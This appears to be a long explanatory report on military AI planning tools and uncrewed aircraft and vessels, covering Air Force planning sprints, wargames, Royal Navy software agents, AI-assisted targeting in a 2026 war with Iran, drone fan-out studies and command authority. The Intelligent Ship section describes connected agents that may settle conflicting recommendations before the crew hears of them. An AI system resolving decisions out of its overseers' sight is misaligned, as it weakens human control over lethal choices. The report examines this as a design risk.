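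Clark and colleagues listed other limits of the games. They assumed that engineers had already solved the problems of supply, communications, autonomous craft and control software. The enemy followed a script, although the referees could adjust it. The games had no enemy commanders, so they could not test one of the main arguments for a mosaic force, which is that it would confuse the enemy's commanders.

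The players' trust in the software is perhaps the most useful finding. Its designers had prepared for players to reject its plans and were surprised at how readily they accepted them. Some players thought it had features that it didn't. The rules encouraged acceptance, because players who rejected a plan could not write their own and had to change the tasks and try again. Even so, experienced people trusted a simple program after a short time, so an officer's trust in a planning tool is weak evidence that its plans are good.

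### The Air Force's planning sprints

The Air Force has since tested working software in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week sprint, software developers work alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft during combat, and build tools for one step of the battle managers' job. Most of the published figures come from articles by Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the wing that hosts the experiments. The articles give headline results but not the number of trials used to produce them.

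DASH 1 took place in April 2025, with four companies, an Air Force coding team, and American and Canadian battle managers. The software had to suggest which actions were possible, allowed and desirable for a given object, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. The battle managers first worked through a simulated battle without the tools and then faced similar problems with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that they made decisions seven times faster on average with the tools. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate. Practice may explain some of the gain in speed, because the battle managers used the tools only in the later runs.

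DASH 2 followed in the summer, with six companies and the Air Force's own team. The task was to choose the best available weapon system for destroying a target. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, an officer would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem, so a tool this fast also has to rank its answers well.

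Henley described the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when the weapon may not be able to detect its target.

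The two accounts are compatible, because people make unworkable plans too. But Breaking Defense's calculation that the software was 400 times faster leaves out the time a person needs to check the plans. Subtle errors take more expertise to find than absurd ones. The developers had only two weeks, and some of the errors were easy to fix. In one case, Henley reported, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

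### The 97% result

DASH 3, held in September 2025, required complete courses of action, including routes, timing, fuel and supporting units. British battle managers joined the Americans and Canadians. Some of the problems were standard air force work, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft whose bases had been attacked. Others were less familiar, such as investigating a strange radio signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift.

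The software generated plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard. These figures come from Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. He also said his team had seen no hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact).

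Ohlund later explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* why the comparison was hard on the human participants. The organisers had deliberately put them under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space, cyberspace and electronic warfare. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. They had an hour for the problems.

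The data was also unfamiliar to the battle managers, who normally work on classified networks with real figures for weapons and sensors. Getting new software approved for those networks can take months, so the Air Force used unclassified approximations. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with the commander's intent and tables showing how likely each weapon or jammer was to work. Unlike the best tools, people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure.

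Developers at the company behind the winning tool had also done a lot of preparation, putting all the data into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into something the software could use. The 19 minutes and the 97% don't account for this work, which somebody would have to repeat in a war whenever the data changed.

The simulation also could not fully model weather, so the organisers added events such as airfield closures by hand. The high score in DASH 3 is therefore little evidence that the developers had fixed the subtle error Claude gave as an example from DASH 2, in which a tool ignored the weather.

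The Air Force also compared the best of several tools with typical human performance. Comparing the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team, would have been fairer. The headline figures compare plans made by software with plans made by people, so they don't measure how well a human-machine team performs. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the battle managers, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a good place to start. Those figures don't show whether people improve such plans or add mistakes, which is the more important question for a commander.

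Still, a gap of 49 percentage points is large, and some of the conditions that hurt the people's performance are common in war, when officers face unfamiliar problems with too much to read and too little time. The result is good evidence that software can help with such problems when someone has prepared the data well, but it doesn't show that software would beat an experienced crew at its usual work. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

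### When planners trust a bad plan

In a US Army War College wargame about the Pacific in July 2025, one team used Donovan, a Scale AI tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o language model. The team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed and started from what it produced. The plan looked reasonable but ignored resource limits, and the team took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one member defended the plan because "the machine said it was okay."

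Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, concluded that the first draft had anchored the team's thinking, keeping later ideas too close to it, and that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They also reported that language models in the college's experiments could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or retain information over long periods.

In another exercise that month, students had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the instructor considered an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf took this as a sign that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. One exercise can't support such a broad claim, especially as the scenario didn't mention Taiwan and the students missed it too. The exercise also gives some evidence against anchoring, because the students'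 final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal. It is also dated, because it concerns GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. Models have improved so much since then that GPT-4o's weaknesses in calculation and geography are a poor guide to what a current model can do. A planning tool can also use a conventional solver for the arithmetic.

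Anchoring comes from the people using a tool, so a better model doesn't remove it and may make it worse. Users learn to check plans that are wrong one time in three, but if only one plan in a hundred is wrong, they may have stopped checking by the time it appears.

### Joining the tools together

In a May 2026 experiment called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), the Air Force combined the three steps it had tested separately. One tool suggested what to do about an object, another matched weapons or other capabilities to that action, and a third built a course of action with the necessary support. Each run used tools from three developers, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. An Air Force Research Laboratory program, which the service calls an orchestrator, passed data between the tools.

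This is closer to real planning than the earlier sprints, but errors can now pass from one tool to the next. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time. A later tool might catch an earlier mistake, or it might produce a detailed, convincing plan based on it.

The battle managers also had to look for faults in the software's reasoning. Developers sat behind them and made changes as they worked, and members of the Space Force took part for the first time. Captain Adam Sochia said his team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). This is one captain's estimate, and the team's week of practice may explain some of the gain. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early data showed much faster decisions,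 as in the previous sprints, but that the analysis was not finished. The Air Force gave no accuracy figure to compare with the 97%.

The Air Force held another DASH experiment in July 2026 and reported on it in September. A member of the Space Force led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenarios. According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, software measured each run as it happened, so crews and developers could see at once whether a tool had helped. The article doesn't give the measurements.

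The organisers also began to use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Ohlund said that the new problems were ambiguous and had no perfect answer. They are more like war than choosing a weapon for a known target is, because a real enemy reacts. They are also harder to score, because experienced officers may disagree about whether a feint was wise, whereas judges can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel.

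### Software agents aboard a warship

Britain's Intelligent Ship project tested several AI tools on a simulated warship with serving Royal Navy personnel. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, ran it with more than ten suppliers, and the second phase ended in March 2022. *The UK's Intelligent Ship project*, by Tate, Purvis and colleagues, describes a network of software agents, programs that each handled one kind of decision. One planned the ship's movements, for example, while another assessed threats and coordinated the response.

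The agents worked with different members of the crew as the situation changed. Five of them helped the commanding officer plan a route. If the ship suffered damage, a partly different group helped the warfare officer and the marine engineering officer work out what the ship could still do and how to deal with fire and flooding. When an agent needed information, it sent a request through the network, which selected an agent to answer. The designers could also require a person to approve an agent's output before it went any further.

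The team compared two arrangements over a mission that included a submarine, an air attack and damage to the ship. In one, the agents worked separately and people carried information between them. In the other, the agents exchanged information directly and advised the crew as a group. Connecting the agents made the crew feel less rushed, mainly during the air attack and the damage control. But it seemed to reduce the crew's awareness of the situation during planning and transit. It also seemed to lower their trust in the system.

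The crews used the connected agents first, when they had less practice, so inexperience could explain their lower awareness, as Tate and colleagues acknowledge, and perhaps their lower trust. It can't easily explain why they felt less rushed, since people usually feel more rushed when a task is new. The lower time pressure is therefore the more convincing result, though it rests on the crews' own ratings and the software was still immature. The team also didn't compare either arrangement with how the Royal Navy works today.

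Agents with different jobs can disagree. After a missile hit, for example, the agent that assesses threats might recommend a fast turn to bring weapons to bear, while an agent that manages damage might recommend slowing down to limit flooding. If people carry information between the agents, an officer sees both recommendations and chooses, but if the agents are connected, the conflict may be settled before the crew hears of it. Tate and colleagues concluded that such a system needs a way to arbitrate between its agents, and recommended more research on how it should do this and when people should step in.

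The project also tested whether an enemy could predict the ship's changes of course. Another program tried to forecast them from information that an opponent might be able to observe, and it was right between 50% and 90% of the time, depending on how precise the forecast had to be. A planner that always picks the highest-scoring route may help an enemy guess where the ship is going.

More recently, the Royal Navy has put an AI tool called Saga aboard the aircraft carrier HMS Prince of Wales, according to Shephard Media's *Artificial intelligence*. This is a sign of confidence in the tool, but little evidence of how well it works.

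The US Navy's work at its Maritime Operations Centers has even less public evidence behind it than the British trials. In the April 2026 talk about AI that would recommend courses of action, Vice Admiral Vernazza cited some measured improvements, but they came from better training and preparation. Taylor reported that ships leaving maintenance completed their missions at twice the previous rate and that some training courses became 13 weeks shorter. For AI, Vernazza announced a new master's programme at the Naval Postgraduate School, which may produce officers who can run proper trials.

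### AI in the war with Iran

AI battle management had its largest combat use so far in the 2026 war with Iran. Most of the public evidence is about target processing, which means turning intelligence and sensor data into a list of things to attack, ranked by importance and often with a suggested weapon. Much less is about coordinating ships and aircraft, which means deciding where and when each one goes and with what support.

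Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using several advanced AI tools to sort through data. According to DefenseScoop, he did not name the tools, and he said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that other officials said the Pentagon had used the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command also used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven.

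Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts that at ten times what was possible before Maven. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but this isn't how long an officer spent on each decision, because many people worked in parallel and could have prepared some strikes in advance. In an earlier Army demonstration, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had needed about 2,000 people in 2003, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. These figures strongly suggest that the software speeds up targeting, but they don't show how often it was wrong.

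On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 168 people, many of them children. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* warns that people have blamed AI for mistakes even without evidence that anyone used it. Without such evidence, nobody can count Minab as a software failure, but the strike shows why the number of targets hit is a poor measure of success.

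The campaign has not brought a decisive result either. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz nearly nine months after the campaign began. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their designers intended. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said the systems help forces find and strike as many valuable targets as possible but don't address whether more strikes lead to victory. Leaders had confused speed with winning, and software can only pursue the goal that people give it, as with the solver and its weights.

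Public accounts of Maven describe help with choosing targets and weapons. That overlaps with coordination, because someone must then send a ship or aircraft to fire the weapon, but the accounts give no comparable detail about software directing the movements of ships and aircraft. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*, 2026). He was in a good position to judge, but estimating how many aircraft the force would have lost without the tool would require records of what it recommended and what the crews did.

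## How do pilots and ship crews direct uncrewed aircraft and vessels?

Pilots and ship crews give the craft a task, and onboard software determines how to do it. A fighter pilot might tell an uncrewed jet to patrol an area, and the jet's software sets its heading, speed and height. US forces have gone further with this approach than with software that directs crewed ships and aircraft. Uncrewed jets have taken orders from fighter pilots in flight, and an uncrewed ship has deployed with an aircraft carrier. But in each of the four best-documented tests with America's most advanced fighters, one pilot directed only one uncrewed aircraft, while the Air Force has planned for two per pilot.

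### From "patrol here" to a banked turn

Suppose a pilot wants an uncrewed jet to patrol a strip of sky 60 kilometres long and 5 kilometres wide. The pilot selects the jet on a tablet or cockpit display, picks a patrol from a menu and marks the strip on a map. The interface turns these choices into a structured message containing the type of task, the corners of the area and any limits, such as a minimum height. A radio then sends the message over a data link.

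On the uncrewed jet, the message goes to the mission autonomy software, which decides how to carry out a task. It checks that the jet has enough fuel, chooses a flight pattern such as a long oval, and passes a series of headings, heights and speeds to the flight-control software, which moves the control surfaces and throttle many times a second. The jet also sends back its position and status, so the pilot can see whether it has accepted the order.

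The pilot can now ignore details such as the width of the strip. In a level turn, an aircraft's turning radius is v²/(g tan φ), where v is its speed, φ its bank angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second and 45 degrees of bank, a half-turn is about 8.2 kilometres across, so the jet would leave the strip. At 60 degrees it is about 4.7 kilometres across and the jet stays inside, though it pulls 2 g and burns more fuel. A pilot steering the jet by hand from another cockpit would have to manage a turn like this about every five minutes.

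However, "patrol here" doesn't cover every situation. If an unidentified aircraft crosses the strip, the jet could follow it, keep patrolling or ask for instructions. Designers can choose a default or add options to the menu, which then takes longer to fill in. The display can also show the jet's intended route before the jet flies it, much as a pilot reads an instruction back to an air traffic controller. That would catch some misunderstandings, but every confirmation takes a few seconds of the pilot's attention.

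### Flight tests with the F-22 and F-35

The US Air Force is developing uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) for pilots to direct. In the first three tests, an older uncrewed jet, the General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger, stood in for a CCA.

On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 over the Nevada desert. Each aircraft carried a software-defined radio, and the pilot's orders passed through a computing module on the F-22 called GRACE, according to StratPost's *F-22 Commands Drone During LMT, GA-ASI MUM-T Tests*. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports that General Atomics paid for the flight and described it as a "hypothetical mission". The test showed that a pilot flying alone could send orders to another aircraft. Lockheed Martin (2025), which makes the F-22 and took part, called such interfaces "simple and intuitive",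 but that is a manufacturer's opinion, not a measurement of the pilot's workload.

The F-22 and MQ-20 flew together again in February 2026 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, this time using Autonodyne's Bashi interface. The pilot could move the MQ-20's waypoints, send it on a combat air patrol or order it to engage a simulated airborne threat, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*. A flight leader gives a human wingman similar orders. AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22 for Mock Combat* (2026) reported that General Atomics' president said the autonomy had used the MQ-20's own sensors to make independent decisions.

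In mid-2026 a pilot in a parked F-35 used a Bashi tablet to direct an airborne MQ-20 during a three-and-a-half-hour flight. Airforce Technology reports that the system had both a line-of-sight link and one that reached beyond the horizon. A longer-range link would let a pilot send an uncrewed jet well ahead of the fighter. But a pilot in a parked aircraft doesn't have to fly it or look out for enemies, so this was a better test of the connection than of the pilot's workload.

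In October 2026, an F-22 pilot in flight directed an actual CCA, a single YFQ-44A Fury made by Anduril, instead of the MQ-20. According to Airforce Technology, the Fury's software turned broad tactical commands into manoeuvres and simulated combat, but the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or combat tasks. Shield AI later said that its Hivemind software had carried out the pilot's orders. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reported that the company also said Hivemind had flown several CCAs in formation and practised long-range air combat with them. That was a separate test, so it isn't evidence that one F-22 pilot can direct several aircraft.

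According to Chip.pl's *Wystarczyło wydać rozkaz. Pilot myśliwca zrobił coś wyjątkowego z wojskowym dronem* (2026), the Air Force's account of the October flight left out the range and delay of the link, how often the pilot had to step in, and how much the pilot's workload would grow with each extra aircraft. Without these figures, outsiders can tell that the chain from the pilot to the autonomy works, but not how well.

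In U.S. Air Force weapons tests, the Fury fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target in July 2026, and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance did the same in November. The Air Force stressed that people kept oversight of weapon release, but who should hold that authority in combat is a harder question.

### One company's software on another company's aircraft

The Air Force's Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a set of government-owned standards for how mission autonomy exchanges information with the rest of the aircraft. Its purpose is to keep the Air Force from having to return to an aircraft's builder for every improvement, as it must when that company also writes the autonomy. For example, the mission autonomy might send a heading and speed in a standard format, and the manufacturer's flight-control software would fly them. A different company can then supply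 the mission autonomy without rewriting the flight controls.

The Air Force announced in February 2026 that it had used A-GRA to put RTX Collins software on General Atomics' Vengeance and Shield AI software on Anduril's Fury. General Atomics soon reported another flight with the Collins software, but Anduril had not yet flown Fury with Shield AI's. By October, according to Shield AI, an F-22 pilot was directing its Hivemind software. These results are good evidence that the companies can combine their products within months.

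Two aircraft that accept the same messages under a common standard can still differ in how tightly they turn or how far their sensors reach, so autonomy software that performs well on one may perform badly on the other. Each pairing of software and aircraft therefore needs its own safety evidence. If many types of aircraft use one company's software, they will also share its faults.

Anduril and General Atomics won production contracts in June 2026, and the Air Force has asked for $996.5 million to buy Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) in fiscal 2027. It plans to buy more than 150 of the first generation before the end of the decade, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). ExecutiveGov reported that the Air Force also wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all. To reach 500 by then, it would need either much faster production or many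 aircraft of later designs.

### Who runs the Navy's uncrewed vessels?

Sailors direct uncrewed craft from control stations, so they don't have to fly an aircraft at the same time, as a fighter pilot would. USS Theodore Roosevelt is the first carrier with a built-in centre for uncrewed aircraft, according to Defense News' *USS Theodore Roosevelt becomes first carrier with built-in unmanned air warfare center* (2026). The centre will support the MQ-25A, an uncrewed tanker that should free fighters from refuelling duty.

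The Navy has set up small commands for its uncrewed surface vessels (USVs). On 22 January 2026, three lieutenants took command of USV Divisions 31, 32 and 33, part of a squadron in San Diego (Alfaro, 2026, *Commanders of Unmanned Surface Vessel Divisions 31,32,33 Assume Command*). Lieutenants are junior officers who would rarely command a warship. Another lieutenant, who had been a destroyer's fire control officer, took over Division 12 in May. Davidson (2026), in *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 Holds Assumption of Command Ceremony*, explains that division commanders have to develop the tactics and procedures for using uncrewed vessels with the surface fleet. They are doing this while in command and have little time, since the Navy's small USVs grew from four to hundreds during 2025, as Fletcher reported.

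Seahawk, the most prominent of the larger vessels, is 42 metres long and weighs 145 tons. In autumn 2026 it became the first large USV to deploy with a carrier strike group when it sailed with the Theodore Roosevelt. When its maker, Leidos, delivered it in 2021, it was unarmed and carried surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Navy has not released Seahawk's current configuration, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*.

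According to Leidos (2026), Seahawk can follow waypoints without GPS, obey the international rules for avoiding collisions, steer around closed areas and switch to another communications path if one fails. In principle, an operator can tell it where to go and which areas to avoid, and leave the steering to the software. Leidos says that its vessels and software have covered more than 200,000 nautical miles autonomously, but that total doesn't show how often people took over.

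Public accounts of who operates the uncrewed ship Seahawk conflict. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) reports, citing a Leidos release, that personnel from the Roosevelt operated it during the RIMPAC naval exercise near Hawaii. But Leidos's September release names a sister vessel, Sea Hunter, as the only medium uncrewed surface vessel (USV) at RIMPAC. A Navy photograph, Plummer's *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2026), is better evidence. Its caption identifies a robotics specialist from USV Division 13 operating Seahawk by local remote control during training in April. So specialists from a USV division operated Seahawk at least some of the time, and sometimes steered it directly.

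The Navy has not settled who should command such vessels across the fleet. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, has suggested a single commander for all uncrewed systems. Bradley Martin, a retired captain now at the research organisation RAND, would rather leave them with existing communities, such as surface ships and aviation, so that everyone gets used to working with them. Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* reports both views. A single commander could stop each community from inventing its own methods, but would add another headquarters for a strike group to coordinate with.

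Seahawk also adds work for the crewed ships around it. It is slower than the carrier, so the group needs tactics that keep it from falling behind, and it may need fuel more often than the other ships. The oiler USNS Guadalupe has practised refuelling it, and Captain Garrett Miller, who oversees the Navy's surface development group, said that Seahawk "can't be an anchor", according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment*. Even if its autonomy were perfect, a destroyer's captain would still have to plan around its slow speed and the lack of a crew aboard to repair it.

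In June 2026, an Army Apache helicopter went down off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz. About two hours later, a 24-foot uncrewed boat called Corsair picked up the two crew members and took them to a place where a helicopter could hoist them aboard. Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026) reports that Task Force 59, the Navy's uncrewed-systems unit in the Middle East, operated the boat. Corsair's top speed is 35 knots, so it was at most about 70 nautical miles away when the Apache went down.

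Saronic, Corsair's maker, says the boat can carry out missions with little human help. Operators stay connected to it by data link, according to TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew*. The Navy hasn't said whether software or a person steered the boat over the last few metres to the crew in the water. The rescue is strong evidence that an uncrewed boat can be useful in an emergency, but it reveals little about how much the boat did on its own. Fabey reported in *US forces use USVs for first combat operations* that three Corsairs struck an Iranian naval base in one-way attacks in July, the first US combat use of sea drones.

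The Navy plans to have 83 uncrewed vessels by fiscal 2031, alongside 299 crewed warships, according to Navy Times. Miller expects up to 30 medium USVs and thousands of smaller ones in the Indo-Pacific by 2030. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* reports a separate aim of 36 medium USVs by the end of fiscal 2027. That looks ambitious, because the Navy chose seven companies' designs for sea trials only in May 2026. With thousands of boats, the Navy will need each operator to look after many of them.

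### Other countries' programmes

Several other countries are working on the same idea. In November 2025, China's air force released video of a GJ-11 stealth drone flying with a J-20 fighter. China has also built a two-seat J-20, and many Western analysts think the second crew member could direct drones. In Australia, the crew of an E-7A radar aircraft controlled two Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bats in 2025, and a Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile that December. Turkey's Kızılelma, made by Baykar, had shot down a jet-powered target a few days earlier. General Atomics plans to build variants of its CCA in Germany. The Spanish shipbuilder Navantia has announced plans for a 75-metre autonomous vessel. Kongsberg and Thales have proposed an uncrewed submarine hunter to Britain, but the Royal Navy has not set a requirement for it, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed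 systems when the mothership goes down?*.

### How many craft can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers call this number fan-out. It depends on two times, which Crandall (2009) defines. Neglect time is how long a craft keeps performing acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must spend on it to keep its performance acceptable or restore it. Then

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

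If a craft can manage alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to six others before returning to it, so the fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7. An operator with seven craft has no spare time and can keep up only if they need help one after another. In practice, two will sometimes need help at once, and one will have to wait. If queueing adds an average of 20 seconds to each interaction, the average interaction effectively takes 40 seconds and the fan-out falls to 120/40 + 1 = 4.

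Besides waiting in a queue, a craft may wait while the operator notices that it needs help and works out why. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, included such delays in a simulation of several uncrewed aircraft. The predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation, and by 36% even with a highly automated system that called on the operator only for exceptions. Better autonomy lengthens neglect time, but an operator who has not looked at a craft for ten minutes may need longer to understand its problem.

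Measured values vary a lot. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a search-and-rescue experiment in which the robot had incomplete information about the task. Fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could make its own plans and 1.66 for one that could not. An earlier study by Olsen and Wood, described in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), found that the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight. A figure from one task is therefore a poor guide to another, and neither task is much like air combat.

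The doctoral dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) argues that the older models are too optimistic. One reason is that neglect time doesn't separate what the craft can do from how the operator behaves. An operator may leave a craft alone because it is doing well, or because another craft is in trouble. The older models also assume that an operator deals with one craft at a time, so they don't cover an order given to a whole group.

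### What happens when operators get more drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested six experienced drone pilots with 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones. The drones inspected buildings automatically while the pilots watched them on a three-dimensional map in a headset. The pilots could steer a drone by hand or give it new waypoints, and they had to deal with GPS failures and possible collisions. The researchers paused each seven-minute run three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening and what would happen next.

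| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (10-point scale) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Ten drones inspected almost twice as many points as five, but the pilots knew much less about what each drone was doing. A commander who looked only at output would miss this loss of awareness. Output per drone fell further with 15 drones, perhaps partly because the test had only 532 points to inspect. If each point counted once, 15 drones could not have averaged more than about 35 each.

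The pilots also worked differently as the number of drones grew. One explained that with a few drones he could improve the plan, but with many he concentrated on keeping them all safe. Another called five drones comfortable and ten "pushing it", and said he would fly 15 only in a simulator. With six participants, the exact figures are uncertain, but the shift from directing the drones to dealing with their problems makes sense. It would matter in combat, because a pilot who only responds to alarms is no longer directing the drones.

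One pilot in the study placed waypoints before the drones took off because he expected the default plan to cause trouble with 15 drones. Another confused the waypoints with the scan data on the map and became unsure what the drones were doing. Two suggested grouping the drones by building and directing each group as a whole. Group orders would save time, but a mistaken order would send several drones to the wrong place.

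Software can also advise the operator. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), people who had worked with an advising program thought they could manage 7.54 drones with it and 6.83 without it. The gain is modest and based on their own estimates. FleetScape's pilots also disagreed about the best number. Two preferred 15, and one of them found it satisfying to cover most of the area.

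The number of craft can also change during a mission, as some run low on fuel and others arrive. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) found that people's workload stayed the same or fell after small increases in the number of drones, and tended to rise after decreases. Large increases made people less accurate. If the same holds in the air, a pilot who has just received several more aircraft may make more mistakes without feeling overloaded, so asking pilots how busy they feel isn't a sufficient test.

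One person can supervise much larger groups when the craft coordinate among themselves. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, though the person's workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. It also describes DARPA's CODE programme, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. These results are encouraging for a Navy that wants thousands of small boats, provided their operators have no other job.

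### Two aircraft per pilot

A fighter pilot who directs uncrewed aircraft also has a fighter to fly. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said the planned fleet of 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) assumed two for each of 500 advanced fighters. The attraction is that the CCAs would carry extra missiles. An F-22 carries six AIM-120s internally, and two Fury CCAs with four each would bring the total to 14, according to Chip.pl.

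With the times in the fan-out example, two uncrewed aircraft would take 40 of every 140 seconds of the pilot's attention, or 29%, and four would take 57%. The pilot also has to fly the fighter, watch for threats and talk to other crews, and the uncrewed aircraft are most likely to need help when the pilot is busiest. So even two aircraft, well below the fan-out of seven, may be too many during a fight.

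The F-22 and F-35 tests had half the planned number of uncrewed aircraft per pilot. In July 2025, however, the Air Force Research Laboratory announced that the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E had each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries, another type of uncrewed jet, in a training scenario. The bigger gap is in measurements of pilot performance. To justify the ratio, the Air Force would need to compare how well the same pilots fly and fight with zero, one and two uncrewed aircraft, including when an order goes wrong. According to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, it plans to fly both the Fury and the Vengeance in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, which would be a good opportunity to start making these comparisons.

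## Who decides, and who answers for the decision?

Under military rules, a person answers for every decision about a ship or aircraft, even if software proposed it or did some of the work. A group commander decides what the craft should do, its captain or pilot decides whether it can do so safely, and officers with delegated authority decide when to fire. Holding a person responsible is straightforward when that person has enough time and information to judge, but much harder when an officer has a few seconds to approve a shot, or when a bad plan combines small errors by people in several commands.

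### Authority before AI

In US doctrine, operational control of ships and aircraft is the authority to organise forces, give them missions and set their objectives. Tactical control covers only the movements and manoeuvres needed for an assigned mission. If a fleet commander lends a destroyer to a carrier group under tactical control to help defend the carrier, the group commander can station it north of the carrier but can't send it away to hunt smugglers. NATO uses the same terms with slightly different meanings. Software in a multinational network therefore needs a record of who may order each craft to do what, so that it doesn't assign tasks that nobody had the right to give.

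Captains answer for the safety of their ships no matter who gives the orders. Under US Navy Regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility is absolute, and delegating work doesn't reduce it. A captain who is asleep when a junior officer runs the ship aground is still responsible, and would be if software had been steering.

Under civil aviation rules, the pilot in command has final authority over the operation of the aircraft, and air forces have similar rules. This authority covers handling the aircraft but not choosing its mission. A fighter pilot on patrol can turn back because of an engine fault but can't decide to patrol somewhere else. On some larger military aircraft, authority is already divided between one person who commands the mission and another who is responsible for flying safely.

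A mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 showed what can happen when crews aren't sure whose instruction takes priority. The collision-avoidance systems on two aircraft told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who could not see those instructions, told the first crew to descend. That crew obeyed the controller, both aircraft descended, and 71 people died. Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots must follow the onboard system if it conflicts with the controller. A military network that sends tasks to craft with their own safety software needs a similar rule before a conflict occurs.

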